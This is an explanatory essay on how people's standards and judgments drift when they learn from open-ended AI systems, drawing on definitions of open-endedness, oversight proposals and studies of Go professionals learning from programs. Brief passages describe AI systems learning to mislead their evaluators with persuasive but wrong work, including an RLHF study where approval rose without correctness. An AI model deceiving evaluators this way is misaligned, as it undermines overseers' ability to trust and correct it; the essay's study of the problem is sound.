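# How human judgment changes when people learn from open-ended AI systems

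## Why the limits of human approval move

An open-ended AI system keeps producing things that are new to the people watching it and that those people can learn from. Unlike most AI programs, which their makers consider finished once they do a set job well, such as labelling photographs, it has no end point. Interest in building such systems began in artificial life, a field that evolves populations of computer programs, and has since spread to mainstream AI research, partly because evolution, science and art all seem to achieve a lot without a fixed goal.

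People who watch an open-ended system also change, because they learn from what it produces and judge each new product in light of the earlier ones. This matters for safety because a natural way to control a search without a goal is to let it continue only where people understand and approve of the results. If watching the system changes what people understand and approve of, the limit moves during the search. People could be gaining understanding, or they could be gradually replacing their own standards with whatever the system happens to produce.

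### What makes a system open-ended

In the Google DeepMind position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain open-endedness with the example of a system that designs aircraft. Each design is an artifact, meaning anything a system produces that a person can examine, such as a game move, a proof, a picture or a research idea. The observer is whoever examines the artifacts. A mouse may find every design new, but it learns nothing because it cannot grasp the principles of flight. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can understand every design but may find none of them new. A human student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

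Novelty and learnability have exact mathematical definitions, but the ideas are simple. A system has novelty if, once the student stops learning, any later design is followed by another that the student finds even harder to predict. It has learnability if each further design the student studies makes the coming ones easier to predict. A definition with only one of these conditions would count some television noise as open-ended. Pure static meets the learnability condition, but a viewer soon learns that it is static and sees nothing new after that. If the set keeps switching between unrelated random patterns, each switch brings something new, but nothing the viewer learned from one pattern helps predict the next.

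A system can stop being open-ended without changing, if the person observing it can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of difficulty. For a long time, each article is surprising and prepares the reader for others. Eventually the reader's memory fills up, they forget what a derivative is, and the article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand when it should have become easier. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such systems stay open-ended only as long as they can "educate" their observers.

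Neither condition depends on approval, though. For example, a student may become very good at predicting the output of a system that designs bad aircraft.

### Keeping the search where people can follow

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) was early in treating open-ended search as a safety problem of its own. It describes a basic tension between creativity and control, which arises because the designer acts indirectly. In ordinary machine learning the designer specifies the desired result and optimises for it, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets only the incentives and environment in which things develop, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. The paper's main example is biological evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction produced human beings without any instruction to produce intelligence, and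 humans then took up goals of their own that have little to do with reproduction.

Ecoffet and colleagues also compared two imaginary societies trying to invent the same technology. One shares all research freely and probably succeeds, but it also makes some discoveries, such as better weapons, that it should have kept secret. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and it hardly progresses. Ecoffet and colleagues did not claim to know where between these two a designer should aim, and said they had few confident recommendations. They thought human input was one direction worth studying. People could do the selecting, change the incentives during a run, or stop an agent before it caused harm. They noted that people are slow and expensive, so a learned model of their preferences might stand in for them. They did not discuss how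 months of selecting might change the selector's own taste.

Later proposals use human input more like a boundary. An observer's endorsed region is the set of artifacts that the observer understands well enough to judge and would approve. The system would search inside that region and be stopped at its edge. Hardly anyone states the proposal this plainly, but parts of it appear in several papers. Hughes and colleagues want open-ended search to head towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. *Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness*, known as *OMNI* (2023), proposes steering the search with a large AI model that has learned a sense of what people find interesting from human writing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, list versions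 that an engineer could build. The search might stay within a small distance of behaviours that people already know to be safe. A budget might cap how much more complex each artifact can be than the one before it, and human overseers might filter which artifacts seed the next round.

The most concrete version concerns AI research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a selected piece of work, who must answer without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If nobody on the team can explain some key aspect of the work, development of that piece stops until somebody can. Bodkin and colleagues propose this because they consider approval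 without comprehension "meaningless". That is a fair reason to require understanding as well as approval, since a person's approval of work they don't understand doesn't show whether the work is good.

### Why the edge does not stay put

An endorsed region belongs to a particular observer at a particular time. Suppose the system shows the aerospace student a tailless aircraft in October, and the student rejects it because they can't see what would keep it steady. By May the student has studied forty more designs and approves the same drawing. The student's endorsed region now includes the aircraft because the system was learnable, and that learnability was half of what made the system worth running.

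Approval can also move because people often do not have a full set of criteria before they see the work. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that make things, notes that the criteria for open-ended artifacts include preferences that "emerge only after inspection". It recommends a dated record of what evaluators will accept that separates fixed constraints from preferences that are still developing. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) asks whether a system capable of real discovery must be able to revise the evaluative criteria. If so, the system would help change the limits of approval as well as test them.

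Drawing the region once, on the first day, and never redrawing it works badly for an open-ended system. Novelty means that there is always a later artifact that the first-day observer would find harder to predict. Unless the difficulty levels off, the search eventually reaches things that this observer could not have followed, and the rule then either halts the search or confines it to variations on what people already know. The alternative is to redraw the region as people learn, which makes the safeguard only as good as their learning. Most of the proposals above do this implicitly. Bodkin and colleagues, for instance, do not require anyone to understand the inner workings of a model better than the industry generally does, so that part of their test rises or falls with the industry's understanding.

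Sheth and colleagues say that guidance for an open-ended system needs continual updating because the system and its environment evolve. Likewise, in their formal account of failed certification, an observer uses what they know at one moment to judge an artifact acceptable, and a later artifact then turns out to be unacceptable to the same observer. The formula does not cover cases where the artifact stays the same and the observer comes to accept it.

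### Bringing people along, or bringing them round

To deal with these moving limits, Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building "should have the ability to bring human observers along with it." People can direct a system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces, and this gets harder as the artifacts grow more complex. If people lose that understanding, they can no longer provide informed oversight. The system also stops being learnable for them, so by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues suggest developing better tools for interpreting what the system has made and building systems whose purpose is to teach the people watching.

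The argument is attractive because it makes safety and usefulness a single requirement, so a developer who cares only about usefulness has reason to meet it. Its weakness is that learnability, as defined, guarantees that observers get better at predicting the system, but not that they get better at telling good artifacts from bad ones. Hughes and colleagues also want informed oversight and benefit to humanity, but these don't follow from their definition.

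Sheth and colleagues use the same definition of open-endedness and warn, in a short passage on the reshaping of human values, that learning from a machine could go wrong. An AI system may learn to mislead the people who evaluate it by producing work that is persuasive but incorrect. In an open-ended system each artifact feeds into later ones, so the effect can compound until inaccurate scientific claims, biased policies or deceptive practices come to seem normal. Long exposure may shift a society's norms, and they fear this could end in a loop in which "human preferences adapt to machine-generated outputs" and nobody ever aligns the system to human values.

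The passage is a conjecture, worded with "can" and "may", and it confuses mistaken judgments with changed standards. An evaluator who accepts a false theorem because the proof looks convincing has made a mistake without changing their standard for theorems, whereas a community that no longer minds whether its theorems have proofs has changed its standard. The passage also gives no test for harmful adaptation, although people often benefit from adapting their preferences to new things. Even so, it identifies a failure that the requirement of Hughes and colleagues does not exclude. Observers could follow and predict the system at every step and still reach an outcome they would earlier have had good reason to refuse.

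### Co-adaptation

The loop that Sheth and colleagues describe requires influence in both directions, an idea much older than current AI. Mackay (1990), in the doctoral dissertation *Users and Customizable Software*, used the term "co-adaptive phenomena" for cases in which human behaviour and the environment affect each other. Here, co-adaptation means that people change in response to a system while their judgments select what it produces next, or its developers use those judgments to train it.

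Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, is a simple example of a system that people guide by selecting. A visitor looked at a set of pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked the ones that appealed to them. The program then made mutated copies of those pictures for the visitor to choose from again. After several rounds, with no set target, the visitor could publish the result to a shared archive, where others could breed from it. The home page displayed pictures that earlier visitors had rated highly or bred from most often. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) point out that everyone who bred pictures had therefore first seen a sample of the archive, which "will surely influence their judgements" of how novel a new image is. They take this as evident and do not measure it. If they are right, the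 pictures earlier visitors chose influenced the taste of later ones.

Visitors changed their aims as well as their sense of what was new. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a visitor whose picture of an egg mutates into something like a teapot, and who then pursues the teapot instead. The sequence of clicks would be the same whether the visitor discovered an existing liking for teapots or came to like them because the program offered one.

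In the training kind of co-adaptation, a company collects people's choices and fits its model to them. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe this for recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained recommender influences their next choices, which are used in the next round of training. They complain that researchers can rarely see the whole loop, because the available data typically omit the recommendations that came before users' choices and how often the platforms retrain. Research on closer forms of collaboration has similar gaps. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven, and only eleven followed people beyond a single episode.

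Not everyone regards human adaptation as a danger. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of more than 400 papers, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) object that alignment research usually treats human values as fixed. One half of their framework is "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adjust to AI systems. This is close to what Hughes and colleagues ask for, but "adjust" also describes what Sheth and colleagues fear.

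### One sign with two explanations

Suppose the aerospace student approves 30 of the first hundred designs and, a year later, 80 of the latest hundred. This could happen for several reasons, all of which can be true at once. The student's understanding may have broadened: they always wanted safe, quiet, efficient aircraft and can now recognise them in unfamiliar shapes. The student's standards may have changed because every design the system produced was noisy, and after a year they no longer count noise as a fault. Through co-adaptation, the designs may also have improved by the student's original standards, because the student's choices steered the system all year.

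In each case, an outsider sees growing approval. An overseer whose rule is to keep the system inside the endorsed region will find the rule easier to meet every month, because the region has spread to cover what the system makes. Asking the student is unlikely to show whether their standards have drifted, because a person whose standards have drifted can sincerely say "I understand these better now", and may be right. A comprehension audit would catch a student who approved designs without being able to explain them, but it would pass one who can explain exactly how the aircraft works, including why it is so loud, and no longer minds the noise.

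## What can change in an observer

In Hughes and colleagues' definition of an open-ended system, an observer has a predictive model, which they use to guess what the system will make next, and a loss, which measures how badly a guess missed. The model changes as the observer studies more artifacts, but the loss must stay the same. There are good reasons for this restriction, though it means that the definition can describe changes in people's knowledge but not in their standards.

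### Novelty and learnability as inequalities

The artifacts are numbered in the order the system produces them, and ℓ(t, T) is the loss when an observer who has studied the first t artifacts tries to predict a later artifact T. Because a system may be partly random, Hughes and colleagues average the loss over everything it might have produced and write the average as E[ℓ(t, T)]. A large value means that the observer finds artifact T hard to predict after studying the first t.

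A system has novelty if:

> for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer learns nothing after time t, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer would predict worse. An artifact that is easy to predict may follow a hard one, as long as a harder one comes eventually.

A system has learnability if:

> for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

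Here the artifact stays the same, and the loss on it falls as the observer's knowledge grows. Some invented losses show both conditions at work:

| Artifacts studied | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 50 | Loss on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The loss increases along each row, which is novelty, and decreases down each column, which is learnability. After seeing 30 artifacts, the observer predicts artifact 60 as well as they could predict artifact 50 after seeing ten.

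Each television example violates one inequality. Static fails the novelty condition because, once a viewer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, every future frame has the same expected loss. When the set jumps between unrelated channels, learnability fails because studying the old channels does not lower the loss on the next one. Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models trained on a fixed collection of data. An observer who could model that collection would eventually have nothing left to learn from the language model, although a person with an ordinary memory might never reach that point.

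This form of learnability is very strict, because each extra artifact must improve the observer's predictions of every future one. People forget, as the reader of Wikipedia did, and they also differ in skill. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its play becomes novel to an average player earlier in its training than to an expert. At some point the average player can no longer learn from it, because its moves are too unlike their own for them to work out how to improve. An imaginary oracle who knew perfect play would never find AlphaZero novel. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker condition, in which further study may sometimes make predictions worse, as long as the probability of this stays below a small threshold.

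Hughes and colleagues also give a version based on compression. The observer writes a description of each new artifact, using what they have already seen to keep it short. The artifacts are novel if a frozen observer needs longer and longer descriptions, and learnable if more study shortens them. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. A description may leave out some detail, so here too somebody has to decide beforehand how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

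### Why the loss must stay fixed

The loss also represents what the observer finds interesting, and Hughes and colleagues have no separate term for interestingness. They treat the interesting parts of an artifact as the features that the observer decides are useful to learn about. Their example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers, who ignores the font and looks closely at a method that gives good results. The student's loss would count wrong guesses about the method but not about the font.

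Hughes and colleagues add in a footnote that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others that were novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. A student could similarly judge a pile of papers without reading them, by thinking about some other line of research.

Another reason to keep the loss fixed is that losses at two dates are comparable only if the observer measures them in the same way. Suppose the aerospace student predicts the shape of each new aircraft with an error of 2 and its noise with an error of 6, and the loss is the average, 4. If the student stops caring about noise and leaves it out, the loss falls to 2. This drop would count as learning under the learnability inequality, although the student predicts both features no better than before.

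The fixed loss is therefore sensible for defining learning, but it leaves out a student who comes to care about different things. It also concerns interest, not approval, since a safety inspector may find a dangerous design extremely interesting without approving of it.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) requires only that, after any given time, the process eventually produces something "new according to this observer's perspective". The observer may be an algorithm or a person who cannot explain their judgments, and need not learn anything. A naive observer might therefore count a program as open-ended if it set itself the goal of counting to ever higher numbers. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that a more demanding observer could insist on artifacts that are "substantially new". But because the definition does not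 fix how demanding the observer must be, a process that had stopped producing anything the observer found new could count as open-ended again if the observer became less demanding.

Some researchers in artificial life go further and include conceptual change in their definition of open-endedness. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) recounts how Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish variation within a model of a system from changes to the model and changes to the concepts used to build it. They regard variation as normal in any changing system and call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing the deeper changes. A loss function written in advance might have no term for a property that nobody yet had the concepts to describe, so the more open-ended a system is in this sense, the harder it is to judge by a measure chosen at the start.

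The newest rival definition comes from *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026), which raises another objection, that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. The paper studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. It counts only the information the agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Suppose there are ten machines and each always pays its own fixed amount, a number with endlessly many decimal places. One pull reveals an infinite amount of information, but the gambler never needs more than about 3.3 bits, enough to name one machine out of ten. Under this definition, an environment is open-ended only if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires useful information at a steady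 rate.

Their example of a qualifying environment has infinitely many switches, each of which adds or subtracts a hidden amount of reward. Most switches reduce the reward, but about one in six increases it, so an agent can always do better by finding more good ones. This describes progress better than novelty and learnability do. But it depends on a reward function that belongs to the environment from the start and never changes. Other researchers model rewards that an AI system can alter, but in Zhu and Van Roy's setting there would be no difference between the agent learning what is good and the reward changing to suit the agent.

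### Estimated risk at two dates

Safety researchers have added judgments of acceptability to this framework. Sheth and colleagues write M(t) for what the observer can predict after seeing t artifacts and h(A) for the harm that artifact A would do. The estimated risk is then the harm that the observer expects, given what they know:

> R(t, A) = E[h(A) | M(t)].

The observer certifies an artifact as acceptably safe if its estimated expected harm is no higher than a limit ε, and certification fails when a later artifact exceeds that limit. Sheth and colleagues treat alignment the same way, replacing expected harm with an "alignment loss". A low alignment loss means that, under the observer's model, the artifact is close to human values. They point out that novelty and learnability don't imply alignment, which needs a separate notion of human values that they don't define.

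In both formulas for failed certification only the artifact varies, but in practice the observer changes too. Say that in October the student estimates the risk of the tailless aircraft at 0.30, well over a limit of 0.10. In May they estimate the risk of the system's newest design at 0.08. The fall of 0.22 could mean that the system now makes safer aircraft, or that the student now sees less danger in the same kind of aircraft. Showing the student the old design again in May separates the two:

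> R(May, new) − R(October, old) = [R(May, new) − R(May, old)] + [R(May, old) − R(October, old)].

If the student now puts the old design at 0.12, the first bracket is −0.04 and the second is −0.18, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a change in the student's judgment. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) makes a similar correction to ratings of research ideas. It uses the change in each person's rating of one unchanged idea to adjust their later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

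Asking how the October student would have rated the new design might divide the fall differently. If they would have rated it 0.35, the new design is worse than the old one in that student's judgment, and the change in the student accounts for more than the whole fall. By May nobody can ask the October student, although a similar person who never saw the designs in between might give a rough answer.

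The student accounts for 0.18 of the fall, but this figure doesn't show what changed in them. In the formula for risk, the harm function and the limit don't vary with time, so only the observer's knowledge can change. The alignment loss depends directly on the observer's state and has no separate symbol for the values the observer judges by. A fall in it could therefore mean that the student understands the aircraft better or that their idea of what matters has changed.

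### A rule for accepting an artifact

A small rule makes these possibilities easier to separate. It is an illustration and not a published model. The student rates every aircraft from 0 to 10 on stability and on quietness, multiplies each rating by a weight for how much that property matters, and accepts the aircraft if the total reaches a threshold:

> accept if (weight 1 × perceived stability) + (weight 2 × perceived quietness) ≥ threshold.

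Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the threshold is 4. In October the student sees the tailless aircraft as (4, 2), with 4 for stability and 2 for quietness. Its score is 3, so the student rejects it. By May the student accepts it, and any one of three changes would be enough to explain this. The student may have learned how the wings keep the aircraft steady and now see its stability as 7, which raises the score to 4.5. They may have become less demanding, so the threshold is now 3. Or they may have stopped caring about noise, so the weights are now 1 and 0 and the aircraft scores 4.

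If the new rating of 7 is closer to the truth, the student's estimate has improved and their standard has not changed. A lower threshold or new weights change the standard the student applies to the same estimates. The student approves the aircraft in every case, but their judgments of two more aircraft can show which change occurred. One is mediocre in both respects, at (3, 3), and the other is fairly stable but extremely loud, at (4, 0).

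| What changed in the student | Tailless aircraft, first seen as (4, 2) | Mediocre aircraft (3, 3) | Loud aircraft (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, rejected | 3, rejected | 2, rejected |
| Stability of the tailless aircraft now seen as 7 | 4.5, accepted | 3, rejected | 2, rejected |
| Threshold now 3 | 3, accepted | 3, accepted | 2, rejected |
| Weights now 1 and 0 | 4, accepted | 3, rejected | 4, accepted |

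A student who has changed only by learning something about the tailless aircraft still rejects the mediocre aircraft and the loud one. A student with a lower threshold accepts the mediocre one, and a student who no longer minds noise accepts the loud one.

This works only if the student's perception of the two test aircraft has not changed. If they used to underrate the stability of every aircraft by 3 points and no longer do, they would now see the mediocre one as (6, 3), score it 4.5 and accept it, and they would see the loud one as (7, 0), score it 3.5 and reject it. A lower threshold would produce the same pattern, so the test items should be ones whose properties the observer already knew well at the start. Two items are also too few when several things change together. A student who accepts both might have lowered the threshold to 2, or might have stopped caring about noise and also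 lowered the threshold a little.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, fitted a rule like this to real judgments. The model treats mathematicians as weighing measurable features of a theorem, such as the length of its proof relative to its statement. The higher the weighted total, the more likely they are to single the theorem out. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors mark some theorems as main results, put some on lists and give some of them names. A single set of weights for all these practices kept between 91% and 99% of the above-chance accuracy that each practice could reach with its own weights. In research papers, individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with the shared weights.

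Gangloff also fitted weights to papers from 2010 to 2018 and applied them to papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026. The old weights predicted which results appeared in the recent papers' introductions about as well as weights fitted to the recent papers did, which gives no sign that mathematicians had begun to weigh these features differently. But accuracy here measures only how well the weights rank one theorem above another, and the ranking would stay the same if everybody lowered their threshold. The features are also measurements that a computer makes of the text, so if mathematicians had learned to see more in a short proof while keeping the same standards, this would appear in the model only as a change of weights.

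Health researchers have studied similar changes for decades under the name "response shift", because patients' ratings of their own quality of life can change when their health has not. They distinguish recalibration, where a patient's internal scale moves, reprioritization, where some parts of life come to matter more than others, and reconceptualization, where the patient redefines quality of life. Recalibration is close to a moved threshold, and reprioritization is a change of weights. A student who stops considering noise at all is closer to reconceptualization, because quietness is no longer part of what makes an aircraft good to that student.

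Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found that 130 had detected at least one such shift. However, the studies had tested for 4,868 separate effects and found only 793, about 16%. The shifts were usually modest. The median size of recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the median for changes in priorities or meaning rarely exceeded 0.15. So people's standards can move when their circumstances change greatly, as in serious illness, but a researcher should not assume they have in any particular case.

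The rule oversimplifies by giving the student a full list of weights from the start. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift" among people grading language model outputs, whose criteria changed to fit the outputs in front of them. It compares this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly found that people were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen some output, but it questions whether this is real drift or only a response to the particular outputs.

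The doubt is justified. If a student had seen only quiet aircraft, noise would never have affected their judgments, and they might honestly leave it off the list. They would add it after encountering the first loud one. Their stated weights would then have changed, even though they may always have disliked noise. What people say they care about is therefore weak evidence of what they do care about, unless the examples they have seen varied enough to test it.

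### Misled estimates

The table has a serious gap because a student who has been misled can give the same answers as one who has learned something true. Suppose the stability of the tailless aircraft really is 4, but a very convincing simulation from the system has led the student to see it as 7. This is a misled estimate, meaning that the student's view of the aircraft has become less accurate. Their threshold and weights have not changed, and they still reject both test aircraft. A misled estimate can even move in the right direction. If the true value is 5, a change from 4 to 7 increases the student's error from 1 to 2.

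Questioning the student cannot separate the two. Somebody has to check the aircraft, by flying it or testing a scale model in a wind tunnel. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In tests on answering questions and writing programs, the training raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. Evaluators became more likely to call wrong answers right, and to do so with confidence. The training changed the answers, but the evaluators' idea of a correct answer may have stayed the same. An overseer who saw only the approval figures would have concluded that the model was improving.

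Such a check requires an outside standard. Engineers can measure noise in decibels, and a proof checker can test a proof. Reports about a person's own life have no outside standard, and as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* puts it, "the respondent is his/her own standard". The same is probably true of judgments about whether a picture is beautiful or a research question is worth asking. A change in these judgments may still be an improvement, but it is much harder to tell whether the person now judges better or has been misled.

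### Many small rounds

Each change described so far happens in one jump, which an attentive student might notice. But an open-ended system produces artifacts for months, and its observers can change in steps too small to notice.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) examines preferences when people cannot perceive small differences in value. In its example, somebody likes coffee with one cube of sugar and dislikes it with five. They are given 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, so they are indifferent between them, but they are not indifferent between the first and the last. If they swap each cup for the next 400 times, they end up with coffee they dislike, without having made a swap they could object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*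 describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves somebody badly although each choice seems fine when they make it.

The same thing can happen to the student's threshold. Suppose it falls by 0.02 each round, too little for anyone to notice on a ten-point scale, because the student compares every new design with the last one they accepted. After 50 rounds the threshold is 3, and the student accepts the tailless aircraft even though they see it exactly as they did in October. After 100 rounds it is 2, and they also accept the loud one. If they had compared every design with the original threshold and failed to notice only differences below 0.02, the threshold could not have fallen below 3.98.

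How far the threshold moves depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size. If it were equally likely to rise or fall by 0.02 each time, it would typically end up only about 0.2 from where it began after 100 rounds, because most of the steps would cancel out. If every step went the same way, it would move 2, ten times as far. Co-adaptation could push the threshold steadily in one direction, since a system that builds on whatever the student last accepted will keep offering designs near the edge of what they accept.

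Most learning happens a little at a time, so small steps are not a sign that something has gone wrong. But an improving estimate stops changing once it is accurate. When the student sees a stability of 7 as 7, further evidence keeps them there. A threshold or a set of weights has no true value at which to stop, and a misled estimate keeps moving for as long as the system produces persuasive material.

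This affects two of the safeguards that Sheth and colleagues list. A complexity budget limits how fast things change, but not how far. Keeping the search close to known safe behaviours limits how far they change, but only while nobody adds newly accepted behaviours to the safe list.

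## Communities that learned from machines: Go and mathematics

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more of the board than the opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. By the end of 2017 professionals could study with similar programs on their own computers. Go therefore provides an unusually good record of experts learning from a machine that is better than they are. Players have written down their moves for centuries, so researchers can compare play before and after 2016, and the rules determine the winner regardless of taste.

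### Better moves once the programs arrived

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study scored each move using KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. KataGo picked the move it would have played and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the chance of winning is 52% after KataGo's move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

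Scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the database. They called this move novel, a simpler sense of the word than in the definition of open-endedness. After the programs arrived, novel moves came earlier in the game.

Novel moves also came closer in quality to other moves. Before the programs, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to roughly 0.09. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement. Players may instead have learned to judge positions better first, which then allowed them to depart from familiar moves.

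An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), gives a better idea of when the learning began. It took 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020 and measured how far each fell short of the move chosen by Leela Zero, another open-source program. The average move fell short by 3.49 percentage points of winning chance, although half fell short by less than 1.7. This gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly only after Leela Zero was released in October 2017, mainly in the first 50 moves of the game. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement.

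Shin, Kim and Kim attribute the delay to what the programs let people see. DeepMind published AlphaGo's moves but not the calculations behind them, and professionals argued about what the moves were for. Later tools showed the moves the program was considering, its estimate of the winning chance after each, and its reply to any alternative the player tried. They conclude that players learn from a machine's reasoning and not from its actions alone. That may be right, but the tools also let players get an answer about any position, including those from their own games, as often as they liked. And a list of winning chances is reasoning only in a loose sense, because the player still has to work out why one number is higher than another.

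### Players who could not study with the programs

The gap might have narrowed after 2017 for some other reason, such as better coaching. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did not see the artifacts. The 2023 study has no such group because it compares professionals only with their predecessors. The 2020 study has one, drawn from the South Korean army.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they reach 29. Players in the army live on a base, enter at most about one tournament a month, and have neither the time nor the computer to study with a Go program. Shin, Kim and Kim compared players who were serving when the programs appeared, and so had no access to them for at least six months, with players who were not serving. After the open-source release, the players with access narrowed their gap by 0.278 percentage points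 more than the soldiers did (standard error 0.094). In the months between AlphaGo's victory and that release, the difference was 0.076 points, well within the margin of error.

An improvement of 0.278 points is small for one move, but a player makes dozens of moves in an opening. Over roughly the first 150 moves in the same data, winners had an average gap of 3.43 and losers 3.88, so the effect of access was more than half the usual difference between a winner and a loser.

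Army life could have harmed the soldiers' play for reasons unrelated to computers, such as missed practice against other people. Shin, Kim and Kim checked this with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect of service, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. When the soldiers did get to a tournament, they could also learn from opponents who had studied with the programs, which would make the measured benefit of access too small.

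### Copying or understanding

A player who only memorised a program's moves would also score better, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in the 2023 study. They excluded the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have entered a sequence that nobody had played before. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence would run out. They concluded that memorising cannot be the whole explanation.

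The conclusion is fair, but dropping the matching moves is a weaker test than it looks because it removes only exact copies. Several moves in a position can be almost equally good, so a player who had memorised KataGo's second choice, or another program's first choice, would count as having differed from the machine. Replies to an opponent's departure are better evidence, although players can also memorise the answers to common departures.

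Players certainly did some copying. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that the share of moves matching a program's choice grew very significantly after 2016 in the first 50 moves of a game, and much less in later moves. It attributes this difference to openings being easier to imitate than the rest of the game. This fits the 2020 study, where the improvement was mostly in the opening.

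Measuring how closely players match a program cannot show whether they understand it. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament game and later confessed. The player's average gap from the program over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game, against 2.35 in the player's other 51 games. The case is evidence that the measure works, as Shin, Kim and Kim argue, but someone who had learned to play that well unaided would have got the same score. Experiments can examine understanding more directly, for instance by testing whether people keep a machine's strategy once the machine has gone, as *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) did, or whether chess grandmasters can apply ideas extracted from AlphaZero.

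### When the yardstick is wrong

Both studies use a program's evaluation to measure the quality of a move, and the players were learning from programs of the same kind. If KataGo overrated some type of position and professionals learned to do the same, KataGo would score their moves higher, and their judgment would appear to have improved when they had actually learned an error.

Game results give an independent check on a program's opinion, because the rules decide who wins and the difference between winners and losers shows that the opinion is related to the result. But this check only works within a game. Every decisive game between two professionals has one winner and one loser, so professionals as a group won half of those games in 1950 and half in 2021. Their results against each other therefore cannot show whether the whole profession has improved, or reveal a mistake that all professionals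 made.

Testing the whole profession requires an opponent from outside it. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player (and not one of the researchers), played three games against KataGo, each with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. In *go lives*, Lantz discusses the match with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, who estimates that professionals win only about one game in ten with the same handicap against FineArt, another strong program.

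Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo is weaker evidence of progress since 2016 than it seems. Nobody played under the same conditions before the programs arrived, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The games against FineArt were casual, at a minute a move, while Shin had a time advantage over KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Morse also thinks that KataGo ran without some of the settings that make it more aggressive when it gives a handicap.

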